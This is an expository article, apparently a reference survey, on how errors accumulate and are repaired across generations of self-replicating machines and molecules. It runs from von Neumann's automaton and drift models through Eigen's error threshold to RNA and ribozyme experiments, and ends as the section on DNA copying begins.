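# Error accumulation in self-replicating machines: when errors compound and when repair contains them

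## What a self-replicating machine passes on, and where errors enter

A self-replicating machine builds working copies of itself from parts or raw materials in its surroundings. Living cells do this, and so do some computer programs. Errors accumulate when imperfect copies make the next round of copies. Unlike a crack in an ordinary factory product, a fault in a self-replicating machine may pass to all its descendants, along with any new faults each generation adds. The problem comes up in automata theory, molecular biology, proposals for space probes that build more probes, and lately machine learning, where developers train new models on the output of old ones.

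A *replicator* is anything that produces successors that resemble it and can produce successors of their own. A *lineage* is the line of descent from an original replicator. Whether errors ruin a lineage depends first on what each generation passes to the next. The oldest account of this is still the clearest.

### Von Neumann's automaton

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann noted that organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves and, over long stretches of evolution, more complex ones. They avoid what he called a "degenerating tendency", which most people would expect in machines that build other machines. Such a machine seems to have to be more complicated than its product, because it must contain a complete description of the product and the equipment to carry out that description.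 Each generation would then be somewhat simpler than the last.

His own way round it starts with about a dozen kinds of elementary part, floating in large numbers in a reservoir. Out of these parts one assembles four things:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description it receives;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any description, much as a tape punch reads one tape and punches another just like it;
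- a controller, C, which sets A and B to work in the right order;
- a *blueprint*, I(D), which describes A, B and C together. (D is short for A + B + C.)

The machine that reproduces is D with its blueprint, I(D), inserted. The controller first has the constructor follow the blueprint to build a new D with an empty blueprint slot. It then has the copier duplicate I(D), puts the duplicate into the empty slot, and separates the new machine from the old one, leaving two independent copies of D + I(D).

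The machine uses the blueprint twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a string of marks to copy without interpreting them. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, identifies this double use as the fundamental feature of the design because it avoids an infinite regress. If the constructor had to build the successor's blueprint by following instructions, the blueprint would need to include a description of itself, which would include a description of that description, and so on. Because the machine copies the blueprint without interpreting it, the blueprint doesn't need to describe itself. The same history compares the machine to a Lego kit that can both follow and copy its instruction manual, which is also made of Lego bricks.

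In the version that the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describe, the copier and the constructor each destroy the description they work from. The copier therefore makes three copies: one for the constructor to use up, one for the successor, and one for the parent to keep so that it can reproduce again.

The machine builds its successor from a blueprint stored on tape instead of inspecting and copying its own body. One reason is that probing a working machine disturbs it, whereas a tape stays still while the machine copies it. Another is that copying the body would reproduce every dent and worn bearing along with the design, while a successor built from the blueprint starts without that damage.

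In *Constructor Theory of Life*, the physicist Chiara Marletto (2014) argues that accurate self-reproduction requires this split between a copied part and a rebuilt part under no-design laws, her term for laws of physics that do not already contain the design of living things. She calls the copied part the replicator (a narrower use of the word than the one above) and the rest the vehicle. The one substantial condition is that the laws must allow digital information to exist in physical form. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) restates the result that von Neumann's scheme is both necessary and sufficient for accurate self-reproduction under such laws.

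The claim covers only accurate reproduction. Crystals and short strands of RNA make crude copies of themselves without any such arrangement. The claim also concerns an ideal. Marletto states that real constructors have non-zero error rates and wear out with use, and that "possible", in her theory, means only that physics sets no limit short of perfection on how accurate they can become. A builder may therefore lower the error rate per generation as far as resources allow, but it will still be above zero. The remaining error hardly matters for a single copy, but it can matter in a lineage that runs for a very long time.

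### Which changes the successors inherit

Suppose the machine makes something useful besides copies of itself. Von Neumann allowed for this by extending the blueprint to describe an additional device, F, alongside D. Let F be a water pump. We can then introduce a fault in various places and trace it through later generations.

If the passage of the blueprint that describes the pump is altered, the copier duplicates the alteration, since it does not interpret what it copies. Every later machine carries the altered passage and builds the altered pump, F′, but the line reproduces as well as before. Von Neumann compared this case to the typical non-lethal mutation. An alteration to the passages for the constructor, copier or controller is more dangerous, because the successor built from them will often be unable to reproduce. Von Neumann expected random changes to be lethal as a rule, with some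 chance that a machine would survive with changed traits.

If a machine has an intact blueprint but one badly built pump, later machines don't inherit the defect, because the next pump is built from the blueprint and not copied from the bad pump.

A badly built constructor can pass on its fault even when every mark on the tape is correct, because it builds the next constructor. Not every fault carries over. A constructor with a scratched arm will build an arm without a scratch, but one whose arm reaches a millimetre too far may place every joint of its successor a millimetre out, including the joints that determine how far the successor's arm reaches.

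A faulty copier can introduce errors that outlast its own fault. The constructor builds the next copier from the blueprint, so the fault may well disappear within a generation. But the misprints remain in the successor's blueprint, and even a sound copier duplicates them from then on.

*From Idea to Reality* recounts that von Neumann hoped self-reproducing machines would evolve until they could solve hard problems, and that he included the ability to pass on mutations in his definition of self-reproduction. Inherited mutations can improve a machine or make it malfunction, and the copying mechanism copies both kinds in the same way.

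### Errors in copying, building and learning

A *copying error* is a change to the blueprint during duplication. For example, a file gives the diameter of a shaft as 40 millimetres, but one digit changes during copying and the duplicate gives it as 48. Every copy made from that duplicate will also give 48, however good the copying equipment is.

A *building error* is a defect in the constructed machine although the blueprint is intact. For example, the file still specifies a 40-millimetre shaft, but the lathe cuts it a few hundredths of a millimetre out of round. If the shaft goes into a pump, the pump runs a little rough but doesn't pass the error on. The next lathe, however, may also cut parts out of round if the shaft becomes its spindle.

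Von Neumann's automaton can suffer both of these, but not a *learning error*, which arises when a successor has to infer how to behave from a predecessor's outputs or training signals. For example, a cabinetmaker might leave a narrow gap behind every drawer because the wood swells in wet winters. His apprentice has seen a hundred drawers but never heard the reason, so he assumes the gap is a matter of style. For years his drawers are indistinguishable from his master's. Then he uses a wood that swells more, keeps the usual gap because it looks right, and the drawers jam. He copied the drawings correctly and his tools were accurate, but he misunderstood what the gap was for, and he will teach that misunderstanding to his own apprentices.

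This makes learning errors hard to find. An inspector can check for a copying error by comparing two files, and for a building error by measuring the shaft against the drawing. But the master's intention was never written down in a form that anyone could compare with the apprentice's, and comparing their drawers shows no difference until an unusual order comes in. A machine-learning system trained on an earlier system's outputs is in roughly the apprentice's position.

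### Discrete errors and continuous errors

Another difference between the changed digit and the oval shaft is that a digit has only ten possible values, while a diameter can be off by any amount. This greatly affects how well anyone can correct the two errors.

Telephone engineers met this difference early, because repeaters along a long-distance line copy the signal repeatedly, each receiving it weakened and sending it on. *An Experimental Multichannel Pulse Code Modulation System of Toll Quality* (1948), a paper from the Bell telephone system, describes equipment that turns speech into a code of pulses and spaces. A repeater on such a line only has to detect whether a pulse has arrived. As long as the noise in each link stays below the level at which pulses and spaces could be mistaken for each other, the repeater can send out a new standard pulse, and the received pulses become "as good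 as new", however many times this is repeated. An ordinary speech wave has no standard values to restore, so some of the distortion from every span stays in the signal, and the total grows with the length of the line.

The threshold does not always hold. *Timing in a Long Chain of Regenerative Binary Repeaters* (1958) describes two faults that remain in such a chain. At each repeater, some pulses go out as spaces, or spaces as pulses, and later repeaters regenerate the wrong symbol as cleanly as the right one. The pulses also stray from their evenly spaced positions in time. This timing error is continuous, even though the system is digital. Regeneration corrects only the properties of the signal that the repeater resets to a standard value.

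Von Neumann drew the same contrast for computers. An analogue machine represents numbers by physical quantities such as currents or angles of rotation, and when it multiplies two numbers, the result includes a small unknown amount of noise. Engineers can reduce this noise but never remove it. He estimated that mechanical devices could reduce it to about one part in 10,000 or 100,000 of the largest signal, while electrical ones rarely did much better than one part in 100. A digital machine that multiplies two ten-digit numbers gets all twenty digits of the product right, provided every component stays within its tolerance. He noted that a machine with room for only ten digits must round the result, which introduces a small error. A designer can shrink that error by adding digits, and going from ten to eleven makes the machine only about 10 per cent bigger.

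The drawback of discrete errors is that they can be large. Noise in an analogue machine usually shifts a result slightly, but a wrong digit can occur anywhere in a number, and von Neumann remarked that a single mistake can spoil the entire result of a long computation. Digital copying thus replaces continual small errors with rare ones of any size. This is usually much better for a lineage, because a comparison can find a rare wrong symbol and reverse it exactly.

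Errors in a machine's body can be discrete, like errors in its blueprint, when much of the body is assembled from standard parts that lock into fixed positions. Lego bricks either click together or don't, so a child with clumsy hands builds the same tower as a careful one. Marletto mentions a chemical counterpart, in which molecules snap into place on a catalyst despite a small initial mismatch. A lathe cuts wherever the tool happens to be, so its errors are continuous.

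### Repair, its reference, and three ways to fail

*From Idea to Reality* points out that von Neumann's design has no system for self-maintenance, so damage from outside could easily disable it.

*Repair* is any process that moves a replicator or its successor back towards a reference, or that removes the ones that deviate from it. The *reference* is whatever the process compares them against, and every kind of repair needs one. For example, if a file contains 48 where it should contain 40, detecting the error takes a second copy of the file or a rule that 48 breaks.

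A reference that each generation copies from the last can change along with the parts it is used to check. Suppose each generation of lathes checks its shafts against a steel gauge, and makes the gauge for the next generation by copying its own. Every shaft may fit its gauge while the gauges gradually drift from 40 millimetres. A workshop can avoid this drift in the reference by measuring its shafts against the wavelength of a known light, which is outside the lineage and does not change when the lathes do.

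The environment also provides a rough form of repair, because machines that don't work leave no successors, even if nobody checks them against a blueprint. The reference here is whatever works in that environment. It lies outside the lineage, but it covers only the traits that affect survival and reproduction, so the altered water pump would pass.

*Drift* is the net change in an inherited property over the generations. It is random when the changes in each generation have no preferred direction, and directed when they tend one way, as when a gauge loses a little metal with each use.

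*Functional collapse* is the loss of the ability to replicate or to work. It ends the lineage, which limits the damage. In *objective loss*, the lineage still works and replicates but no longer pursues its original objective. Von Neumann's non-lethal mutant is a small example, if the machine was built to make the pump. A, B and C still work and the machine keeps replicating, but every copy makes the wrong pump. Nothing in the process stops this, and the better the machines are at replicating, the more faulty machines there will be. *Model collapse* is a narrower term from machine learning. It can occur when developers repeatedly train generative models, which learn from examples to produce similar text or images, on the outputs of earlier models. The models still produce output, but it becomes less varied and less true to the original examples.

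So a lineage can keep one thing while losing another, and we have to specify whether "close to its origin" refers to the text of the blueprint, the working of the machine, or the purpose it serves. Von Neumann showed that staying close is logically possible. Given perfect parts and a perfect copier, his thousandth machine would be identical to the first. Real parts and copiers introduce errors in every generation, so whether a lineage stays close depends on how fast errors arise, how many of them repair removes, and whether the reference stays the same.

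## How errors add up over generations, and when they stay bounded

The simplest errors to count are those that stop a machine from reproducing. Suppose each machine in a lineage builds one successor, and each successor has the same chance, e, of a fatal fault. The lineage survives n generations with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.001, the chance of surviving 1,000 generations is about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is about one in 22,000.

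When e × n is far below 1, it roughly equals the chance that the lineage has ended, so ten generations at an e of 0.001 carry a risk of about 1 per cent. When it is far above 1, the lineage has almost certainly ended. Cutting e to a tenth allows about ten times as many generations at the same risk, but at any constant e above zero, the risk still approaches 100 per cent as the generations continue.

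### What it takes to last for ever

A lineage has a chance of lasting forever only if its failure rate falls. If the rates in successive generations are e₁, e₂, e₃, …, the chance of surviving them all is the product (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)… Provided no single rate equals 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … is finite. This is because the negative logarithm of the product is the sum of the terms −ln(1 − e), and each term lies between e and 2e when e is at most one half. The two sums are therefore either both finite or both infinite.

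If the failure rate starts at the same 0.001 as before but falls to 0.001/n² in generation n, the rates for all generations add up to only about 0.0016, and the lineage has a 99.8 per cent chance of lasting for ever. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) measures the total risk of such a future in "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's risk that would be equally dangerous. The total is about 1.64 years when the risk falls with the square of time.

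A falling failure rate isn't always enough to give a lineage a chance of lasting forever. If the rate in generation n is 0.001/n, it shrinks towards zero, but the sum of the rates grows without limit, so the lineage is certain to end. The sum grows so slowly, though, that the chance of survival drops to one half only at a generation whose number has about 300 digits. No builder needs a lineage to last forever. Over a fixed number of generations, the failure rates only have to add up to something small, and a constant rate of one in a billion adds up to just one in a million over a thousand generations.

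The condition is hard to meet over infinite time. If generation n fails at a rate of 0.001/n², the hundredth generation's failure rate must be 10,000 times lower than the first's, and the thousandth's a million times lower, so repair that only holds the failure rate steady is not enough.

These calculations also assume that the failure rate is known and that each generation's risk is independent. A small risk compounds towards certain failure only if each generation faces it afresh. Designers often don't know the rate, because they don't know whether their design has a flaw. Suppose there is an even chance that a design is sound and never fails, and an even chance that it fails at a rate of 0.002 per generation. The average rate is still 0.001, but the chance of getting through 1,000 generations is now 57 per cent instead of 37, and it never falls below 50 per cent however long the lineage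 runs. After 1,000 generations without failure, the chance that the design is sound has risen from 50 to 88 per cent.

### Drift with and without repair

Many errors don't kill anything. They shift a length, a voltage or a setting by a little, and the next generation starts from the shifted value. Let x(n) be the deviation from the reference in generation n. Repair removes a fraction r of whatever deviation a machine inherits, and building then adds a constant bias b and a random error with a standard deviation of s:

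x(n+1) = (1 − r) x(n) + b + noise

With no repair and no bias, the deviation x(n) is the sum of n random errors. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. When each error has standard deviation s, the variance after n generations is ns², and the typical deviation is s√n. With s = 1, the typical deviation is 10 after 100 generations and 100 after 10,000. It grows more slowly than n because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But the lineage has no tendency to return toward zero. From a deviation of 10, the next error is as likely to take it to 11 as to 9.

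Even weak repair keeps the variance from growing without limit. Repair multiplies the inherited deviation by 1 − r, and so the variance by (1 − r)², after which building adds s² again. The larger the variance, the more repair removes, so the variance settles at the value v where repair removes as much as building adds. This gives v = (1 − r)²v + s², a calculation taught at TU Delft. Solving for v and taking the square root gives a spread of s/√(1 − (1 − r)²). For s = 1 and r = 0.1, this is 1/√0.19, or about 2.3.

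Even if repair removes only 1 per cent of the deviation in each generation, the spread stays bounded and settles at about 7. For small r the limit is close to s/√(2r), so cutting r by a factor of 100 makes the final spread only about ten times larger.

Without repair, bias adds b to the deviation in every generation, for a total of nb after n generations. With repair, the average deviation grows until it reaches b/r, where the amount repair removes, r times the deviation, equals the amount bias adds. QuantEcon's *AR(1) Processes*, an economics lecture on this equation, has an example with r = 0.1 and b = 0.1. Processes that start around −3 and 4 converge on the same distribution, centred on 1. Repair erases the effect of the starting point and pulls towards 0, but the average cannot stay at 0 because bias still adds b when there is no deviation to remove.

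| Generations | Spread, no repair | Spread, r = 0.1 | Shift from a bias of 0.1, no repair | Shift from a bias of 0.1, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.3 | 1,000 | 1 |

Stronger repair reduces the shift but never removes it. Even at r = 1, when each generation corrects all of the inherited shift, the new bias b remains. Eliminating b requires finding its cause.

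A small bias is also hard to notice. If b is a hundredth of s, measuring a few machines would show only noise. Without repair, the bias grows in proportion to n and the noise in proportion to √n, so the bias equals the noise after (s/b)² generations, or 10,000. With r = 0.1, the bias always stays smaller than the noise, settling at a tenth of s while the noise settles at 2.3 times s.

So far we have assumed that the gauge used for repair is accurate. If it is wrong by an amount d, repair pulls each machine towards d instead of 0, which has the same effect as adding a bias of r × d. The lineage then settles at (r × d)/r = d. Stronger repair brings the lineage to this wrong value sooner but doesn't change the value.

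*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an online article about self-replicating space probes, describes a parent probe whose length sensor reads 1 per cent high and which passes on the same error when it calibrates its offspring's sensor. Each calibration may also add a small random error, as when each generation of lathes copies its steel gauge from the last. The gauge's error then typically grows like s√n, where s is the typical size of each new error and n is the number of generations. Even well-repaired machines drift with the gauge, because they are repaired to match it.

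Even when the spread of deviations settles, individual machines can still cross a limit. With a spread of 2.3, a deviation of 10 is very rare. But if such a deviation is fatal, each generation has a small, roughly constant chance of reaching it, so the lineage's chance of survival still shrinks towards zero. When the drifting property is the machine's objective, the lineage can continue after crossing the limit, so the time before a crossing matters in a different way.

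### Errors that change the next error rate

The calculations so far took the error rate from outside the lineage. But a machine with slightly faulty tools may build a successor with worse ones, so that the error rate in one generation determines the rate in the next:

e(n+1) = f(e(n))

The chemist Leslie Orgel's recursion for errors in the cell's protein-making machinery has this form. A *fixed point* is an error rate that stays the same from one generation to the next, so that f(e) = e. It is stable, meaning that a lineage near it stays near it, when the slope of f there is below one. This is because a rate that is off by a small amount d will be off by about d times the slope in the next generation. A slope of 0.5 halves the deviation each generation, so it dies away, while a slope of 2 doubles it.

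When the slope is negative, the deviation switches sides in each generation, and it settles only if the slope's absolute value is below one. Drift with repair is the simplest example, with a slope of 1 − r. If repair removes one and a half times the deviation, the next generation is half as far away on the other side, so the deviation still settles. If repair removes two and a half times the deviation, the next generation is one and a half times as far away, and the deviation grows with each correction.

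*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* gives the rule f(e) = ce² for nested layers of majority voting, where c is a constant and e is the error rate left by the layer below. If the same rule held from one generation to the next, it would have a stable fixed point at zero, where the slope is 0, and an unstable one at 1/c, where the slope is 2. The unstable point would be the threshold between error rates that shrink and those that grow. With c = 100, the threshold is 1 per cent. A lineage that starts at 0.9 per cent would fall to about 0.001 per cent in six generations, while one that starts at 1.1 per cent would rise to about 21 per cent in five.

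Under this rule the error rate can fall all the way to zero, because no new errors enter. A more realistic version adds a floor of new errors, say 0.001, and a ceiling, say 0.5, above which the rate can't rise:

f(e) = 0.001 + 100e², or 0.5 if that is smaller

Now there are three fixed points. The rates 0.11 per cent and 50 per cent are stable, with slopes of about 0.23 and 0. The third, 0.89 per cent, is unstable. Its slope is 1.77, so a lineage on either side moves away from it. A lineage that starts at 0.8 per cent therefore recovers to 0.11 per cent, while one with the same design that starts at 1 per cent reaches 50 per cent in its sixth generation.

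A temporary disturbance can do permanent damage to such a lineage. If a burst of radiation pushes the error rate from 0.11 to 1 per cent for a single generation, the rate keeps climbing after the radiation has stopped. A slow rise in the floor of new errors can also do permanent damage. As the floor rises from 0.001 to 0.0025, the lower stable rate rises to 0.5 per cent, where it meets the unstable one. If the floor rises any further, both disappear, leaving 50 per cent as the only fixed point. Once the lineage has reached 50 per cent, lowering the floor again doesn't bring it back, because 50 per cent is stable at the old floor as well.

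The error rate in these machines never exceeded 0.5 per cent before the jump, so monitoring it would have given little warning. A better warning is slower recovery from small disturbances, which happens because the slope at the good fixed point approaches one as the floor rises.

Even in the good condition, the lineage has a constant error rate above zero. If those errors are fatal, a lineage with an error rate of 0.11 per cent has an even chance of ending within about 615 generations.

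### Copies that share a mistake

A lineage can lower its risk by keeping more copies, even if no single machine becomes more reliable. Suppose each of N copies fails with probability μ in a given generation, the failures are independent, and the survivors replace any losses. The probability that all the copies fail in that generation is then μ^N. Eubanks imagines storing data on one hard drive in the first year, two in the second, and so on, rebuilding any drive that fails. If each drive has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a year, the data has a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

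Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, prove that a lineage can have a chance of lasting for ever without adding a copy every year. The number of copies need only grow with the logarithm of time, provided the growth isn't too slow for the failure rate. Suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of failing in each generation, and the lineage adds a copy whenever its age has grown fivefold. After a million generations it has only nine copies, yet its chance of lasting for ever is about 44 per cent. If it adds a copy only when its age has grown tenfold, it is certain to end, because the chances of losing every copy in each generation no longer add up to a finite number.

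These results depend on the copies failing independently. Eubanks points out that if some event, such as a giant comet impact, has a constant chance ε of destroying the whole population each year, the chance of surviving n years is at most (1 − ε)^n, however many copies there are. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks of this kind to dominate in practice. In the example with a 10 per cent failure rate, the chance of losing all three copies separately is one in a thousand. If there is also a shared risk of one in a thousand, a fourth copy adds little protection and a hundredth adds almost none.

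The shared risk may come from the design. Eubanks describes a game in which a player can act or pass on each turn. Acting is safe on odd-numbered turns, except odd multiples of 999, when it is fatal. A thousand identical players that act on every odd turn do well for 998 turns and then all die on turn 999. A single player that happens to pass on that turn survives, even if its usual strategy is no better than theirs.

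Sandberg and Armstrong quantify this with a toy model in which some copies always survive or fail together, and so count as one, while the rest fail independently. With a thousand copies, the risk of losing everything is μ if they all fail together, the same as for a single copy. If 990 fail together and the other ten are independent, the risk is μ^11. Adding ten independent copies therefore gives far more protection than adding another thousand that fail together.

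Shared mistakes also make copies less useful as a reference. If a thousand blueprints all give the wrong shaft diameter, 48 millimetres, because the file they came from did, comparing them won't reveal the error. For measurements, the loss depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. The average of M gauges whose errors have a correlation of ρ is as accurate as the average of M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ) independent ones. A thousand gauges are equivalent to a thousand independent gauges if ρ is 0, about ten if ρ is 0.1, and one if ρ is 1.

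Machines in the same lineage have correlated errors because they share ancestors. Without repair, two machines in generation 100 whose lines separated in generation 90 share their first 90 random errors, and their deviations have a correlation of 0.9. Any number of such cousins would provide barely more than one independent check. Repair against an outside reference gradually removes the shared errors. With r = 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.81^10, or about 0.12, in the ten generations after the split. A bias in the common design remains, because it shifts all the cousins by the same amount and comparing them can't reveal it.

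### Why a branching population can survive more errors

The single lineage at the start of this section ended with its first fatal fault, because each machine built only one successor. Suppose instead that each working machine builds k successors, and that each successor independently has a chance e of a fatal fault. Each working machine then has k(1 − e) working successors on average. If this number is 1 or less, the population is certain to die out, unless each machine builds exactly one successor and none ever fails. If it is above 1, the population may last forever. Francis Galton raised the same problem in 1873, when he asked how many surnames would disappear because men had no sons.

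With three successors per machine and a failure rate of one half, the average is 1.5. A single line at that failure rate has less than one chance in a thousand of getting through ten generations. For the branching population, let q be the probability of eventual extinction, starting from one working machine. Extinction requires each of the three successors either to fail at once, with probability 0.5, or to work and have its own descendants die out, with probability 0.5q. This gives

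q = (0.5 + 0.5q)³

The extinction probability q is again a fixed point. Its equation has two solutions from 0 to 1, q = 1 and q = √5 − 2 (about 0.24). The slope of the right-hand side at q = 1 is 1.5, the average number of working successors per machine. Because this is above 1, certain extinction is the unstable solution, and the true probability is the lower one. The population therefore has a 76 per cent chance of lasting for ever, even though half the machines it builds don't work. If each machine built only two successors, an average of exactly one would work, and extinction would be certain.

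The summable-rate condition still holds here, even though each machine's failure rate never improves. As the population grows, the chance that every machine fails in the same generation shrinks rapidly, so the sum of these chances over all generations can be finite.

This requires room to grow. Sandberg and Armstrong note that the speed of light limits the number of copies to roughly the cube of the time elapsed, which is still far more than the logarithmic growth required. In a population with a fixed maximum size, the chance of losing every machine at once never falls below some minimum above zero. A thousand machines with independent faults could last an immensely long time before that happens, but a shared fault could end the population in one generation.

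Branching protects only against faults that stop machines from reproducing. Machines with an alteration like the one to the water pump can still reproduce, so their number grows along with the population.

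## Errors in copying the blueprint: the length limit, proofreading and codes

Altered machines that can still reproduce may eventually crowd out the originals. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a blueprint of a given length must be copied to prevent this.

### Eigen's error threshold

Suppose a blueprint has L symbols and copying changes each one with probability u. If the errors are independent, the probability that a copy is exact is

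Q = (1 − u)^L

Suppose also that in each generation s copies replace every original blueprint, while a single copy replaces every mutant. On average sQ of the s copies are exact, so the number of originals changes by a factor of sQ. The number of mutants never falls, because each one replaces itself and the failed copies of the originals join them. The originals therefore keep a lasting share of the population only if sQ is greater than 1. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − u) is close to −u when u is small, turns this into a limit on length:

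L < ln(s)/u (approximately)

For a blueprint of a given length, the error rate at which sQ equals 1 is the *error threshold*.

If the originals reproduce twice as fast as the mutants (s = 2) and copying gets one symbol in a hundred wrong (u = 0.01), the limit is 0.693/0.01, or about 69 symbols. A blueprint of 50 symbols has a Q of 0.605, so sQ is 1.21 and the originals persist. Their share of the population settles at (sQ − 1)/(s − 1), or 21 per cent. A blueprint of 100 symbols has a Q of 0.366, so sQ is 0.73. After ten generations, a population of 1,000 originals would become about 44 originals and 4,500 mutants.

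Copying accuracy affects the length limit more than reproductive advantage does. Cutting the error rate u to a tenth allows a blueprint ten times as long, but raising the advantage s tenfold, from 2 to 20, only raises the limit from 69 symbols to about 300. When ln(s) is close to 1, the limit is roughly 1/u, so a blueprint can have at most about one error per copy on average.

The model assumes an unlimited population, so chance has no effect. It also treats every symbol as essential and every mutant as equally slow, and it ignores the small chance that a later error restores the original. Real blueprints often tolerate a higher error rate than the formula suggests because many changes have no effect. If only 30 symbols in a blueprint of 100 matter, the L in the formula is 30, and the working version persists at an error rate of 1 per cent.

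### Losing the best blueprint and dying out

A population can survive crossing the error threshold. In the 100-symbol example, the population grew more than fourfold while the original blueprint disappeared. It would die out if every error were fatal, because a machine that made two copies would then leave only 0.73 working successors on average.

In a small population, the best blueprint can also disappear by chance. Suppose each copy gains half a harmful error on average, and each error lowers reproduction by 10 per cent. In a very large population, the share of machines with no errors settles at e^(−0.5/0.1), or about 0.7 per cent. In a population of 1,000 that is about seven machines, and sooner or later none of the seven will leave an exact copy. The best remaining machines then have one error each, and in time they are lost in the same way. This process is called *Muller's ratchet*,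 after the geneticist Hermann Muller. Recombination can reverse it, because two blueprints with different errors can exchange parts and produce one with fewer.

If the errors also shrink the population, chance more often eliminates the members with the fewest errors, so errors accumulate faster and the population shrinks further. Biologists call this feedback *mutational meltdown*, and it ends in extinction.

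A fast replicator can also lose to a slower one that tolerates errors better. Let type A make two copies per generation from a blueprint with 50 essential symbols, and type B make 1.5 copies from a blueprint with only ten. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, A wins, leaving 1.90 exact copies on average to B's 1.49. At 1 per cent, B wins, with 1.36 to A's 1.21. B overtakes A at an error rate of about 0.7 per cent, although A's own mutants would not displace it at that rate. This effect is called *survival of the flattest*. On a graph of reproductive rate against sequence, A sits on a sharp peak and B on a lower plateau, where most changes to the sequence do not lower the reproductive rate.

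### RNA that shed its genes

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, studied a blueprint under conditions where it had almost no function except to be copied. They mixed the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, with building blocks and purified replicase, the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube of the same ingredients. They made 74 such transfers, gradually shortening the time in each tube to five minutes so that the fastest-copying RNA would take over.

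After the fourth transfer, the tubes produced no more RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length and its total mass grew 2.6 times as fast. Because the molecules were shorter, new ones appeared about 15 times as fast.

The final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises, according to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. The genes only slowed copying, because the experimenters supplied the replicase and nothing in the tube needed a virus coat. They were lost for that reason, not because copying was too inaccurate to preserve them. More accurate copying would have delayed the loss, but the first RNA with a viable deletion would still have been copied faster than the full-length RNA. The water pump in von Neumann's machine could be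 lost in the same way. If the pump does nothing for reproduction, a machine that loses the whole passage describing it has less to copy and less to build.

A useful gene gives an RNA an advantage over RNAs that lack it only if the benefit stays with the RNA that carries it. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, the RNA carries the gene for its own replicase, the enzyme that copies it, and a mixture of bacterial components makes the enzyme from that gene. Recombination still produces short parasitic RNAs that lack part of the gene and use replicase from their neighbours. But in tiny water droplets in oil, the full-length RNA can keep replicating alongside the parasites, because a parasite in a droplet without full-length RNA has no replicase to copy it.

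### Ribozymes on either side of the threshold

Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024), in *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, tested copying accuracy more directly. Ribozymes are RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions, as enzymes do. The team used each of two RNA-copying ribozymes to replicate a third, the hammerhead, which cuts RNA. A full cycle copies the hammerhead into its complementary strand and then copies that strand back. Over this cycle, the older copying ribozyme copied 81.4 per cent of the letters correctly and the newer one 89.1 per cent.

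The team ran the two lines in parallel for eight rounds. In each round, the new hammerheads had to cut themselves loose from magnetic beads, and protein enzymes then multiplied the ones that came off. In a control experiment, the protein enzymes did not favour particular sequences.

With the older ribozyme, more than half the hammerheads had at least five mutations by round 3, and their cutting activity was barely detectable by round 8. With the newer one, the hammerheads still averaged fewer than five mutations after eight rounds, and the population kept its activity. The failing line didn't die out, because RNA sometimes breaks on its own. Some inactive hammerheads therefore came off the beads anyway, and the experimenters could keep propagating a population that had lost nearly all its function.

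The successful line also changed, and its most common new variants were 3 to 8 times fitter overall than the original. They were 1.5 to 3 times worse at cutting, but the newer ribozyme copied them more efficiently. Selection acted on both abilities together, so it favored variants whose gain in copying outweighed their loss in cutting.

Under the rule of one error per copy, both lines should have failed. Each cycle copied 27 letters, so the maximum error rate was 1/27, or 3.7 per cent, and even the newer ribozyme's rate was 10.9 per cent. Papastavrou and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to strong selection, which raises s, and to the hammerhead's tolerance of mutations. Only ten of the 27 letters allow no change at all. If only those ten mattered, Q would be 0.32 for the newer ribozyme and 0.13 for the older one. A working hammerhead would then need to reproduce 3.2 times as fast as a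 broken one with the newer ribozyme, and 7.8 times as fast with the older one. An advantage between 3.2 and 7.8 would fit the result, though the real requirements are higher because some of the other letters also matter.

The team also cites work on other ribozymes that tolerated at least seven times the error rate the simple rule allows. Seven times the 3.7 per cent allowed here would be 26 per cent, yet the older ribozyme's line failed at 18.6 per cent. The threshold evidently depends on the molecule and on how strict the selection is.

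The newer ribozyme is 182 letters long and can't yet replicate itself. Papastavrou and colleagues estimate that an accuracy of 97 to 98 per cent would probably be enough for RNA to maintain a ribozyme of that size.

Shortening the blueprint is another way to get below the threshold. *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) describes QT45, a copying ribozyme only 45 letters long, which came from a search of about 12 trillion random sequences and further rounds of selection. QT45 assembles RNA from three-letter pieces in partly frozen salt water. It can make its complementary strand and a new copy of itself in two separate reactions, each with a yield of about 0.2 per cent after 72 days. The reaction that makes the new copy needs a chosen set of pieces, including one of six letters.

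The ribozyme QT45 made its complementary strand with an accuracy of 94.1 per cent per letter. When Gianni and colleagues put this accuracy and the effects of QT45's mutations into a population model, active variants made up less than 0.5 per cent of the population. At an accuracy of 97.4 per cent, which another ribozyme has reached, active variants made up about 12 per cent. A short blueprint gives errors fewer places to occur, but most mutations in QT45 damage its function, so being short helps it less than it would if more mutations were harmless. The team also saw RNA fragments joining without the ribozyme's help. This complicated their measurements, but in a natural population such recombination could counteract Muller's ratchet.

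### How cells copy DNA

Cells maintain much longer blueprints. The bacterium *E. coli* has a genome of about 4.6 million letters, and it copies them in three stages.

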